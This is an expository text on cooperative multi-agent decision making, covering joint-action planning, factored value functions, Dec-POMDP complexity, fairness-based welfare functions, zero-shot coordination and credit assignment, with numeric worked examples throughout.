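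The computation is the same whether the agents share a reward or the controller sums their separate rewards. The optimum for a shared reward is best for every agent, while the optimum for summed rewards maximizes the total and may not be best for any agent, as in the field with γ at 0.5. Summing keeps the separate reward functions available, so the designer can report each agent's return, try other weights, and use the fact that some rewards depend on only a few agents, which makes large problems much easier to solve. A designer who writes a single team reward from the start has to weigh the agents against each other while writing it, and nobody can later recover the weights from that reward.

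### Value iteration on the field example

The controller of the field has four joint actions. Joint restraint pays 4 in total and keeps the field, a lone grab by either agent pays 5 and ends the game, and a double grab pays 4 and ends it. With γ at 0.5, the Bellman equation for the field's total value V is

V = max(4 + 0.5V, 5, 4)

Value iteration starts with a guess for V and repeatedly applies the equation's right-hand side. From a guess of 0, the three options are worth 4, 5 and 4, so V becomes 5. A lone grab looks best only because the guess gives a surviving field no value. On the next sweep, restraint is worth 4 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5, and it stays ahead. The next values are 7.25, 7.625 and 7.8125, with the distance to 8 halving each time. The equation holds at V = 8, since 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8, and both agents restrain themselves.

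The controller's update converges to the same values from any starting guess, because taking one maximum over joint actions makes it a contraction again. When the two agents chose separately with γ = 0.9, their update could settle at 2 each or at 20 each. If the controller starts from the lower total, 4, the first sweep gives 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6, and further sweeps converge to 40.

Restraint gives the highest total when 4/(1 − γ) is at least 5, which means γ is at least 0.2. An agent whose partner restrains itself has no selfish reason to do the same until γ reaches 0.6. Between those two values, the controller's plan conflicts with the agents' own incentives.

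### What the optimum guarantees

The one-agent theorem now applies. Some deterministic, stationary joint policy has the highest weighted total from every state, so the controller gains nothing by randomising or remembering the past. If every weight is positive, the policy is also Pareto optimal.

There may be several such policies, however, and they may treat the agents very differently. In the field with γ at exactly 0.2, joint restraint gives returns of (2.5, 2.5), and the two lone grabs give (5, 0) and (0, 5), so all three total 5. A program that keeps the first maximum it finds could give everything to agent 1 because of the order of the actions in a list.

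Even a unique optimum can leave one agent with nothing. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, Ghosh and Shroff, 2023) describes two jobs that compete for one machine. If running the first job yields a reward of 3 per period and running the second yields 1, a controller that maximises the sum of rewards always gives the machine to the first job, so the second never runs.

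The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent pursuing its own reward would follow the plan. This matters only when the agents choose their own actions, rather than the controller setting them all.

### The number of joint actions

Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions, and the controller has to compare them in every state. Garrido-Merchán does the same calculation for other team sizes and gets 25 joint actions for two agents, 3,125 for five and about 95 trillion for twenty. The time to solve the decision process is polynomial in the number of states and joint actions, but the number of joint actions is exponential in the number of agents. The number of states often grows this way too. For example, ten machines with nine possible conditions each have 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, joint conditions. *MALinZero* (2025) describes the same growth in tree search, a way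 of planning by simulation in which every joint action is a separate branch.

Adding agents doesn't always increase the number of joint actions. UoE Agents give the example of a power plant with 1,000 control variables, each with k settings. A single controller has k¹⁰⁰⁰ actions to choose from. If the variables are divided equally among N agents, there are still k¹⁰⁰⁰ joint actions, but each agent chooses among only k^(1000/N). With two settings per variable and 100 agents, that is 1,024 actions per agent, although the agents now have to coordinate. The number of joint actions grows only when new agents add variables to control, as extra robots do.

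The equivalence is also useful in the other direction. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) treats a fully informed team as a single agent whose action has many components, and adapts methods built for teams to single agents with complicated actions.

### Factored planning

In many systems, each part of the reward depends on a few agents only. Guestrin, Koller and Parr, in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, use this to find a joint action without listing them all. Suppose that in some state the value of a joint action to four agents is a sum of local terms:

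Q = Q₁(a₁, a₂) + Q₂(a₂, a₄) + Q₃(a₁, a₃) + Q₄(a₃, a₄)

If we draw a line between any two agents that appear in the same term, we get a coordination graph. Here it is a ring that runs from agent 1 to 2, 4, 3 and back to 1. The method then removes the agents one at a time:

1. Agent 4 appears only in Q₂ and Q₄. For each combination of a₂ and a₃, find the a₄ that makes Q₂ + Q₄ largest, and record that maximum in a table e₄(a₂, a₃).
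2. For each combination of a₁ and a₂, find the a₃ that makes Q₃ + e₄ largest, and record the maximum as e₃(a₁, a₂).
3. For each a₁, find the a₂ that makes Q₁ + e₃ largest, and record the maximum as e₂(a₁).
4. Choose the a₁ with the largest e₂, then go back through the tables to read off a₂, a₃ and a₄.

The result is exactly the best joint action. With five actions per agent, the four steps compare 280 sums and entries instead of 625 joint actions. For a ring of ten agents, the count is 1,030 instead of almost ten million. The reduction depends on the size of the largest table. In a ring, no table covers more than two agents, but if every agent interacts directly with every other, the first table covers all the remaining agents and there is no reduction.

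Actions also change later states, so the local terms have to include future value. Guestrin and colleagues approximate the total value of a state x by a weighted sum,

V(x) ≈ c₁h₁(x) + … + cₖhₖ(x)

where each function hⱼ depends on a few features of the state, such as the condition of one machine. If a machine's next condition depends only on its own agent's action and on the machines next to it, then the expected next value of hⱼ depends only on those few things. Adding this discounted expectation to the local reward therefore gives local terms again, and the same elimination finds the joint action.

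We still have to choose the coefficients cⱼ. The optimal values of any Markov decision process are the smallest numbers that are at least as large as what each action yields under the Bellman equation. For the field, that is the smallest V with V ≥ 4 + 0.5V, V ≥ 5 and V ≥ 4, which is again 8. A linear program can find these numbers, but for a large system it has one inequality for every pair of state and joint action, which is far too many to write down. All the inequalities hold if the tightest one does, and finding the tightest one means maximising a sum of local terms, which elimination can do. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) proves that using elimination in this way turns the exponentially large program into an equivalent one of polynomial size.

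In the multi-agent experiments, each agent decided when to reboot one machine in a network. Rebooting repairs the machine but loses the process it is running, and a dead machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail. A network of 30 machines has more than 10²⁸ states and a billion joint actions, but for each type of network, the running time grew only linearly with the number of machines. The resulting policies earned more reward than those from two earlier methods in which agents learn from rewards or values shared with their neighbours, and came close to an upper bound on what any policy could earn. In a star-shaped network, the agents sensibly rebooted a faulty central server at once, even in the middle of a process, but let an outlying machine finish its process first.

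These results come from one family of problems, and Guestrin and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation has no general guarantee of quality. In *Solving Transition-Independent Multi-agent MDPs with Sparse Interactions*, Scharpff, Roijers and colleagues explain that an exact split is usually impossible because agents that see the whole state can predict what the others will do, so the value of one agent's situation depends on every other agent's situation as well.

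Their own method splits the reward collected along a single sequence of states and actions, which does divide exactly into local parts. In their main example, contractors plan road maintenance, each at its own cost, and pay joint fines when simultaneous works hold up traffic. The planner uses the local parts to compute upper and lower bounds on the total reward each joint action can still lead to, and discards any action whose upper bound is below another's lower bound. Once two contractors have finished the jobs that could interfere, it plans for them separately. The method found optimal policies for cases that earlier methods could not solve. However, it requires that no agent's action changes another agent's state, which rules out the machine network and the field.

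### A controller that sees only part of the state

A controller may have to work from incomplete or noisy observations. It can then keep a belief b, which gives the probability of each state in the light of everything the controller has seen and done. After joint action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(x′) is proportional to O(o | x′, a) × Σₓ T(x′ | x, a) b(x)

where O(o | x′, a) is the probability of observing o if the new state is x′. The belief contains all the information in the history that matters for the future, so the controller faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which beliefs replace states.

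Garrido-Merchán works through a one-step case. A victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability, and two rescuers each get a signal that is right 80% of the time. The pair scores 10 if both enter the correct door and −10 if both enter the wrong one. A single controller receives both signals. They agree 68% of the time, and the door they indicate is then correct with 94% probability. When they conflict, the controller has to guess. Its expected score is 6, compared with 10 if it could see the victim.

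Longer problems are much harder because beliefs vary continuously, so a table can't list them all. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, plan inspections and repairs for systems whose wear is only partly visible. Their solver computes values at selected beliefs and keeps lower and upper bounds on the optimum, so the gap between the bounds limits the possible error. They limited the systems to four components to keep this feasible.

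Teams of separately acting agents performed 0.3% worse on average than the near-optimal central solution when the system needed all four components to work, and 10.3% worse when it needed only one. Comparing the teams only with rules of thumb would have hidden this gap, because the teams beat the best of those rules.

### Welfare functions that are not sums

The reduction to one reward also fails if the designer maximises something other than a weighted sum, such as the return of the worst-off agent. Which agent is worst off depends on the whole plan, so the controller can't settle the choice in one state at a time with the Bellman equation. Ju and colleagues and Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, optimise over visit frequencies instead. Let d(x, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the controller takes joint action a in state x. Each agent's return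 is then a plain weighted sum,

Uᵢ = Σ d(x, a) Rᵢ(x, a)

where the sum runs over all states and joint actions, and Rᵢ(x, a) averages the reward over the possible next states. The frequencies can't be negative, and in every state they must balance the ways of getting there:

Σₐ d(x, a) = ρ(x) + γ Σₓ′,ₐ′ T(x | x′, a′) d(x′, a′)

These conditions are linear, so finding the best frequencies is a convex optimisation problem if the welfare function is concave. The sum, the minimum and the sum of logarithms are all concave. Standard software solves such problems efficiently, and *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets them up for four welfare functions. To turn the frequencies into a policy, the controller takes action a in state x with probability d(x, a) divided by the total frequency of x.

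In the field with γ at 0.5, let r be the frequency of joint restraint. Only joint restraint leads back to the field, so the frequencies of the four joint actions must add up to 1 + 0.5r. Always restraining gives r = 2 and returns of (4, 4). If r = 1 and agent 1 grabs alone with frequency 0.5, the returns are (4.5, 2). In the earlier discussion, independent owners could reach these returns with one random draw at the start. The policy recovered from the frequencies doesn't need that draw, because in each period both agents restrain themselves with probability 2/3 and agent 1 grabs alone with probability 1/3.

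Random choice can be necessary here, although it never improves a sum. If γ is 0.1, joint restraint gives each agent only 2.22, and no deterministic stationary policy does better for the worst-off agent. A controller that tosses a coin to decide which agent grabs gives each agent 2.5. For the two jobs with rewards of 3 and 1, maximising the sum of logarithms gives each job the machine half the time, for average rewards of 1.5 and 0.5. Maximising the minimum gives the job with the reward of 1 the machine three quarters of the time, so each job averages 0.75.

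The designer also has to decide whether to apply the welfare function to expected or actual results, and whether to apply it to each step or to the whole run. For a plain sum, all four combinations agree. Hall and colleagues show how much they can differ for other welfare functions. In their example, a controller assigns a task twice. An agent that does the task alone bears a cost of 10, and if the two agents split it, each bears 8. The table gives the cost to the worse-off agent, so lower is better.

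| What the controller minimises | Split both times | Agent 1, then agent 2 | New coin toss each time | One toss decides who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger expected cost at each stage, added up | 16 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected larger cost at each stage, added up | 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Larger expected total cost | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected larger total cost | 16 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

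The third row applies welfare to returns, which are expected totals. It gives the repeated coin toss a perfect score, although half the time one agent does the task twice. The fourth row penalises this, but a controller that minimises the penalty may have to remember who has already done what. Hall and colleagues handle this by adding each agent's running total to the state, which restores an ordinary Markov decision process but with many more states. The difficulty is general, since *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that maximising the expected Nash product of actual totals is computationally intractable even when the states and actions fit in a table.

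Remembering past benefits can still be worthwhile. Hall and colleagues simulated a bus operator that divides its spare buses between a city and a suburb for a week, aiming to protect whichever gains less. When city demand happened to be high every day, the policies planned around expected results left a large gap between the two areas, while the policy that kept track of past benefits left a much smaller one.

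## Making separate agents carry out the best joint policy

A single controller sets every action, so it can carry out the joint policy it computes. When the agents choose separately, an obvious first step is to give each of them the total reward, so that they all pursue the controller's objective. In the field example with γ at 0.5, this is enough, because restraint earns an agent more whatever its partner does. If the partner restrains itself, the agent gets a total of 8 by restraining and 5 by grabbing. If the partner grabs, the agent gets 5 by restraining and 4 by grabbing.

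Now change one number, so that two agents who both grab get 3 each instead of 2. Under a shared reward, the totals are:

| | Agent 2 restrains | Agent 2 grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 restrains | 8 | 5 |
| Agent 1 grabs | 5 | 6 |

Joint restraint is still best, with a total of 8, but mutual grabbing is now also an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to restraint on its own lowers the total from 6 to 5. Neither agent can raise the total to 8 alone, even though they have no conflict of interest.

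When agents share a reward, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium. If one agent could raise its return by changing only its own policy, everyone's return would rise, so the original joint policy would not have been the best. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, credit this point to Marschak and Radner's 1972 work on the economics of teams. But an equilibrium is not always the best joint policy, and Garrido-Merchán shows that it can fall short by any amount. Suppose two agents get 0 if both choose the first of two actions, K if both choose the second, and −P if they choose differently. Both choosing the first is an equilibrium for any positive P, however large K is.

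Whether agents end up in the worse equilibrium depends on what each expects the other to do. In the modified field, if agent 2 grabs with probability p in each period, agent 1 can expect a total of 5 + p if it grabs at once and (8 + 2p)/(1 + p) if it always restrains itself. Restraint is better as long as p is below about 0.65, so two agents that start by grabbing with probability 0.5 have reason to move towards restraint. But two agents that learned to grab when each received only its own reward have no reason to stop when the designer switches them to a shared reward.

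### Ties

In the original field with γ at 0.1, two joint policies have the highest total, 5. In each, one agent grabs and the other restrains itself. If each agent assumes it is the one that grabs, they follow different best policies, so both grab and the total is 4.

Boutilier discusses two remedies, conventions and learning. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) also mentions communication. A convention is a rule fixed in advance, such as "the lower-numbered agent grabs". Following it takes no extra effort, but every agent must have the same rule and the same numbering. With communication, one agent can announce its choice if there is a channel and the agents know who speaks first.

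Agents that meet repeatedly can learn to coordinate without either. Suppose two agents get 10 if they choose the same one of two actions and 0 if they don't. In fictitious play, each agent counts how often the other has chosen each action, plays its best response to those frequencies, and tosses a coin when the counts are equal. If the agents match in the first round, that action has the higher count and they keep playing it. If they miss, each switches to what the other has just played, so they miss again. The counts are then equal, so both toss again. They toss every second round until they match, and each time they have an even chance of matching permanently, so the chance that they are still uncoordinated after 20 rounds is 1 in 1,024. Claus and Boutilier's reinforcement learners also coordinated quickly in this game, and settled on each of the two actions in about half of the trials.

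Ties also make it harder to say what a situation is worth. Suppose that in every period the agents can either play this matching game or take a safe 7. A controller would count the game as worth 10, but agents who haven't yet coordinated average 5. Boutilier, in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, extends value iteration by adding the state of the coordination mechanism to the state of the world. Here, that means recording whether the agents have matched yet. If they toss coins until they match and then repeat the matching action, the value U of the game before they have matched satisfies

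U = ½(10 + γ × 10/(1 − γ)) + ½γU

With γ at 0.9, U is about 91, compared with 70 from always taking the safe option. With γ at 0.1, U is 5.8 and the safe option is worth 7.8. Patient agents should therefore accept some early failures in order to coordinate, and impatient ones should take the safe option.

### Risky optima

Even a unique best joint action may be hard to learn. Claus and Boutilier's climbing game is the standard example, and researchers still test new methods on it, as in *QSIM* (2026). Each number in the table is the reward both agents receive.

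| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1: B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Two agents who know the table and trust each other to play the best joint action will both choose A. Agents who have to learn the rewards by trial and error usually start by choosing at random. Against a random partner, agent 1 averages −6.3 from A, −7.7 from B and 3.7 from C. Agent 2 averages −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Learning then proceeds as follows:

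1. Both agents come to prefer C, and they get 5.
2. While agent 1 keeps playing C, agent 2 finds that B pays 6, and switches.
3. Agent 1 now finds that B pays 7, and switches too.

At (B, B), any change by one agent alone lowers the reward, and switching to A lowers it by 37 points for both agents. If agent 2 will play either A or B, agent 1 should play A only if it is at least 77% sure that agent 2 will also play A. Claus and Boutilier's learners took this path and stayed at 7. Claus and Boutilier prove that learners of this kind almost surely settle on an equilibrium if they keep trying every action but do so less and less often. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach, and exploring less often can make each step of the climb very slow.

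Agents that observe each other's actions can learn the whole table, but in the matching game Claus and Boutilier found that they coordinated only slightly faster than agents that tracked just their own actions and rewards. Each agent still has to choose its action by averaging over its partner's likely actions, and in the climbing game that average gives A a very low value. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds the same limitation in methods that estimate the value of every joint action centrally during training. The central estimate can reproduce the whole table, but the individual policies can't make effective use of it.

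One remedy is for each agent to be optimistic, judging each action by the best reward it could lead to if the partner cooperated. In the climbing game, A then scores 11 for both agents, more than any other action, so they both choose it. Optimism fails when two joint actions also tie for best. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, the agents get 10 if both play their first action or both play their third, but lose 10 if one plays the first and the other plays the third. The first and third actions look equally good to an optimistic agent, and purely optimistic agents did badly. Agents that weighted their optimism by the chance that the partner would match them reached one of the best outcomes every time. So did agents that combined optimism with ordinary averages, and they lost less while learning. These were preliminary experiments on a single small game.

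### Private information

So far, every agent has seen the full state. In a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, each agent instead receives its own observations. A Dec-POMDP has the same states, joint actions, transition probabilities and single reward as the controller's problem, plus a set of possible observations for each agent. A function O(o₁, …, oₙ | x′, a) gives the probability that agent 1 observes o₁, agent 2 observes o₂ and so on, after joint action a leads to state x′. Agent i's policy chooses an action based only on the sequence of observations that agent i has made. The problem is to find the joint policy with the highest return.

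The two rescuers from the previous section become a Dec-POMDP if neither sees the other's signal. Suppose there is also a penalty for splitting up. A controller that sees both signals never splits them up, so it still scores 6. Each signal is 80% accurate, so if each rescuer follows its own, they split up 32% of the time. Garrido-Merchán calculates that with a penalty of 2, following the signals is the best policy and scores 5.36. If only the penalty changes, to 20, following the signals scores −0.4, and the rescuers do better by ignoring them and always entering the same door, which scores 0. An agent that ignores what it sees may therefore have learned the right policy.

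In longer problems, each agent in a Dec-POMDP needs a belief about its partner's observations as well as the current state, because the partner's next action depends on what the partner has seen. A single controller needs only a belief about the current state.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, prove how much harder this makes planning. With two or more agents, it is NEXP-complete to decide whether some joint policy reaches a given total reward within a fixed number of steps that is smaller than the number of states. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in time exponential in the size of the problem, and "complete" means as hard as any problem in the class.

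The question belongs to NEXP because a computer can write down a guessed joint policy and evaluate it in exponential time. To show that it is as hard as anything in the class, Bernstein and colleagues translate a known NEXP-complete problem into it. That problem asks whether square tiles of given types can cover an n-by-n grid so that all neighbouring tiles are compatible. Because the problem states n in binary, a short description can specify an enormous grid. In the translation, the environment picks two positions at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its position. The team loses a point if

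- the positions are the same but the tiles differ;
- the positions are neighbours and the tiles are incompatible;
- an agent sees the top left corner and doesn't name the tile required there.

Neither agent knows which position the other has seen, so the team is certain to avoid a loss only if both agents answer from the same complete, valid tiling. A controller who saw both positions would only need to choose two tiles that fit each other. The problem is therefore hard because the information is divided between the agents.

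So no algorithm can solve all such problems in polynomial time, a result that doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. Bernstein and colleagues expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time, whereas exact methods for a single controller with incomplete observations take exponential time. The number of possible policies grows quickly even in tiny problems. With two agents, two actions and two possible observations per step, Garrido-Merchán counts 16,384 deterministic joint policies over three steps. Over five steps, there are about 4.6 quintillion.

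These are worst cases, and many real problems have structure that makes them easier. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2004) identify classes of problems that range in difficulty from NEXP to polynomial time. In the simplest class, no agent affects another's movements or observations and the reward is a sum of separate parts, so each agent can solve its own Markov decision process. Letting agents send messages can improve their results, but it doesn't lower the worst-case complexity of any of these classes.

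*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) also gives an exact way to turn the agents' problem into a problem for one controller, a coordinator who knows only the information that all the agents share. The coordinator can't choose actions directly, because good actions depend on private information. It instead gives each agent a prescription, a rule that specifies an action for every piece of private information the agent might have. Each agent then takes the action that its prescription specifies for the information it has. The coordinator keeps a belief about the state and everyone's private information, and faces an ordinary single-agent problem with incomplete observations. The best return is the same in both problems. The agents don't need an actual coordinator when they act, because each agent can work out the prescriptions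 from the shared information, provided that they all break ties in the same way.

The drawback of this method is the number of prescriptions it has to consider. Each rescuer has four: always go left, always go right, follow the signal, or do the opposite. That makes 16 pairs, few enough to check by hand. Garrido-Merchán calculates that if three agents each have eight possible private observations and four actions, each agent has 4⁸ = 65,536 prescriptions for a single step, which makes about 280 trillion combinations. The method is practical only when the agents keep little information private, so a designer who can make more observations public should consider doing so before looking for a better algorithm.

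### Teams that share one policy

Designers often train a single policy and give a copy to every agent, which makes the search much smaller. The agents can still behave differently if they observe different things. Emmons and colleagues study this approach for interchangeable agents that share a reward. They call the shared policy a local symmetric optimum if no small change to it raises the reward. They prove that every local symmetric optimum is a Nash equilibrium, so no agent can raise the reward by changing only its own policy, however large the change.

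The proof assumes that one agent could gain by switching to some action, then shifts a small probability ε to that action for all n agents instead. The chance that exactly one agent switches is about nε, while the chance that two or more switch is proportional to ε². When ε is small enough, the gain from single switches outweighs any harm from several at once. The common change would raise the reward, so the original joint policy was not a local optimum.

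The theorem guarantees stability, but a stable joint policy may be far from the best. In the modified field, if both agents restrain themselves with a small probability ε, the total is about 6 − 2ε. Mutual grabbing is therefore a local symmetric optimum, even though joint restraint is worth 8. The theorem also implies that a designer can improve a team stuck at such a point only by changing at least two members together.

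Requiring identical policies can itself lower the reward. In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, two identical taxis serve one group going home and another going to work. The reward is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. The best identical policy is for each taxi to toss a fair coin, for an average of 1.5. This is an equilibrium, because a taxi whose partner tosses a fair coin gets 1.5 whatever it does. But the equilibrium is unstable. If one taxi starts choosing work 60% of the time, the other can raise the average to 1.6 by always choosing home, and the first can then raise it to 2 by always choosing work.

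Emmons and colleagues proved that, except in certain degenerate games, a local symmetric optimum is stable under small joint changes of this kind if and only if no agent randomises. They found that the best symmetric policy was unstable in 36% to 60% of games with random rewards, two to five players and two to five actions, depending on the size of the game. It was always stable in games designed to reward everyone for choosing the same action.

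Instability helps the taxis because it leads to a better outcome, and numbering them would let the same policy send number 1 home and number 2 to work. In other teams, an identical policy makes sense. Suppose ten robots get a reward of 1 if all choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c. If they can't agree on who chooses b, their best chance of getting the larger reward is for each to choose b with probability 0.1 and c otherwise. This succeeds only 39% of the time, so they should all choose a.

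### Partners from other training runs

Agents who train together can break a tie arbitrarily, and the training score doesn't show how they broke it. In the matching game, agents in one training run may settle on the first action and agents in another on the second. Both runs end with a perfect score, but an agent from one run paired with an agent from the other gets 0. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Agents who train together may come to use the hint "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card", which a new partner can't know.

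Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, test for such private conventions by pairing agents from separate runs of the same training method. They compare the average score of these pairs, called the cross-play score, with the self-play score that agents get with the partners they trained with. If the self-play score is much higher, the agents rely on conventions that their own run happened to produce. Hu and colleagues argue that agents that can't work with partners trained by the same method are unlikely to work with people.

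Other-play is a training method that uses the symmetries of the game to discourage choices that depend on arbitrary labels. It improved how well separately trained agents played Hanabi together, although some private conventions could survive. It can also remove the agents' only way to coordinate. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes two agents who must pick the same card without communicating. With self-play, each training run settles on an arbitrary favourite card, while other-play leaves the agents with nothing to coordinate on. The paper's proposed method lets each agent see what the other is attending to.

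*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much worse agents can do with unfamiliar partners, and how far newer systems have closed that gap. On one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 145 with their own partners and −81 with partners from other runs (cross-play). Chirra and colleagues then had language models write policies as computer programs. The models were told to make each program work with independently developed partners, but they could not see programs from other runs. Claude Fable 5.1 tested its programs with alternative partners it wrote itself. On the same layout, its programs scored 174 with copies of themselves and 172 with programs from other runs. On all six layouts, all four main models had higher cross-play scores than the earlier methods tested, and programs by different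 models also worked well together.

These runs are less independent than runs trained from scratch, because a language model starts each one with the same background knowledge. Memory of the benchmark probably doesn't explain the results, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six layouts and the programs also did well on two new layouts. A shared sense of what is natural to do may well have helped, but people who cooperate with strangers rely on that too.

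A high cross-play score is not enough to show that agents can work with people. In Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, agents trained with a method that encourages randomness scored 24.5 in self-play and 24.4 when paired with agents from other training runs. They scored 4.4 with a bot that follows conventions human players use, although the bot scores 21 with a copy of itself. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.9 with the bot, and 20.3 when the model had a written description of the conventions before writing the programs. Boutilier's first remedy, a convention fixed in advance, therefore also works here, and people can now state the convention in ordinary language.

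Separate runs of one program might also be too similar to stand in for agents built by independent teams. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by varying the network design and other details of other-play in the card game Yokai. Eleven versions played well enough to include. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different ones, so testing across runs was a good substitute here. The result covers one game and one method, and all the versions came from the same research team.

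Cross-play matters most when agents will work with partners they did not train with. If a warehouse owner trains all the robots together and always replaces them together, a private convention does no harm and may raise the return. But if the owner retrains one robot, buys another from a different supplier or adds human workers, the self-play score no longer predicts how well the team will do.

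## Training a team of agents on one shared reward

Even if a team has a clear best joint policy, each agent has to learn which of its own actions help. This is hard under a shared reward because the reward depends on every agent's actions. If a hundred warehouse robots each receive a reward of 1 for every order the team completes, a robot stuck in a corner receives as much as the robots that filled the orders. Working out how much each agent contributed to a joint result is called the credit assignment problem.

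Part of the problem is that teammates' choices add noise to the shared reward. Suppose each of n agents picks one of two actions at random, where one adds 1 to the team's reward and the other adds nothing. An agent can compare the average team reward after each of its own actions, but its teammates' choices add a variance of (n − 1)/4 to every observation. To estimate the difference between these averages with a standard error of 0.25, the agent has to try each action 8 times in a team of two, 72 in a team of ten and 792 in a team of a hundred.

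Under a shared reward, an agent can also be rewarded for doing nothing. Suppose a warehouse has three robots. Only robot 3 can lift an item off the high shelf, and either robot 1 or robot 2 can carry it to the packing station. All three get a reward of 10 if robot 3 and at least one carrier work. As long as robot 1 works, robot 2 gets 10 whether it works or idles, so it doesn't learn from the reward to carry anything. The owner may not notice this until robot 1 breaks down.

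### Difference rewards and the Shapley value

One remedy is to compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken some default action, such as standing still. Write u(a) for the team's reward after joint action a, and cᵢ for agent i's default action. Its difference reward is

Dᵢ(a) = u(a) − u(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

In the two-action example, the subtraction cancels the teammates' contributions exactly, so one trial of each action is enough. The subtracted term doesn't depend on agent i's own action, so the agent ranks its actions in the same order as it would under the team reward. Garrido-Merchán uses this to prove that the game keeps the same deterministic equilibria. Difference rewards therefore reduce noise, but they don't remove the worse equilibria described in the previous section.

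If all three robots work, robot 3's difference reward is 10 − 0 = 10, because the team earns nothing without it. Each carrier's is 10 − 10 = 0, because the other carrier could have done the job. Neither carrier gets any credit, although the team needs one of them.

The Shapley value, which Shapley also introduced in 1953, avoids this by considering smaller teams too. Imagine that the agents join one at a time in a random order, and credit each one with the amount its arrival adds to the team's reward. The Shapley value is the average over all orders:

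φᵢ = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

Here C runs over every group that doesn't contain agent i, |C| is the number of agents in it, and v(C) is the reward when only the members of C work. The three robots have six possible orders.

| Order of arrival | Robot 1 adds | Robot 2 adds | Robot 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
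| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 1.67 | 1.67 | 6.67 |

Robot 3 gets 6.67 rather than 10, and each carrier gets 1.67. Shapley values always add up to the team's reward. Difference rewards happen to do so here, but in one of Garrido-Merchán's examples three agents earn 14 together and their difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, which add up to 15. The Shapley value takes a lot of computation because, like the coco value for many agents, it depends on every possible group, so in practice researchers sample some of the orders.

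*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes Shapley values as training signals for teams of language models but does not test them. Under the Shapley value, an agent can gain from duplicating another's work, although the paper argues that it would gain almost nothing. If either of two agents could earn the team 10 alone and the second adds nothing, each has a Shapley value of 5. The paper's claim is true of the difference reward, which would be 0 for each agent in this example.

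Shapley values can also give agents the wrong incentive. Suppose agent 1 can choose between two methods. The first earns 6 alone and 8 with agent 2's help, while the second earns nothing alone and 10 with help. Agent 2 earns nothing alone. Agent 1's Shapley value is (6 + 8)/2 = 7 with the first method and (0 + 10)/2 = 5 with the second, so it would choose the first, and the team would earn 2 less. Its difference rewards are 8 and 10, so with those it would choose the second. The difference reward is therefore a safer training signal, though the Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide a payment.

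### Earlier results with neural networks

OpenAI Five, a system that played the five-a-side video game Dota 2, started with mostly individual rewards and moved towards a team reward. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a setting called team spirit, written τ. If hero i earns ρᵢ by its own actions and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero's training reward is

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

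If one hero earns 1 and its four teammates earn nothing, then at τ = 0.5 that hero gets 0.6 and each teammate gets 0.1. The developers wanted the team to succeed, which corresponds to τ = 1. But they found that a lower value early in training made the learning signal less noisy, so each hero could first learn to fight.

Other researchers kept the team reward but changed what the agents learn from it. In value decomposition, each agent i learns a score Qᵢ(x, aᵢ) for each of its actions, and training adjusts the scores so that their sum predicts the team's return. Each agent then picks its highest-scoring action. A later method, QMIX, allows other ways of combining the scores, as long as raising one agent's score never lowers the predicted total.

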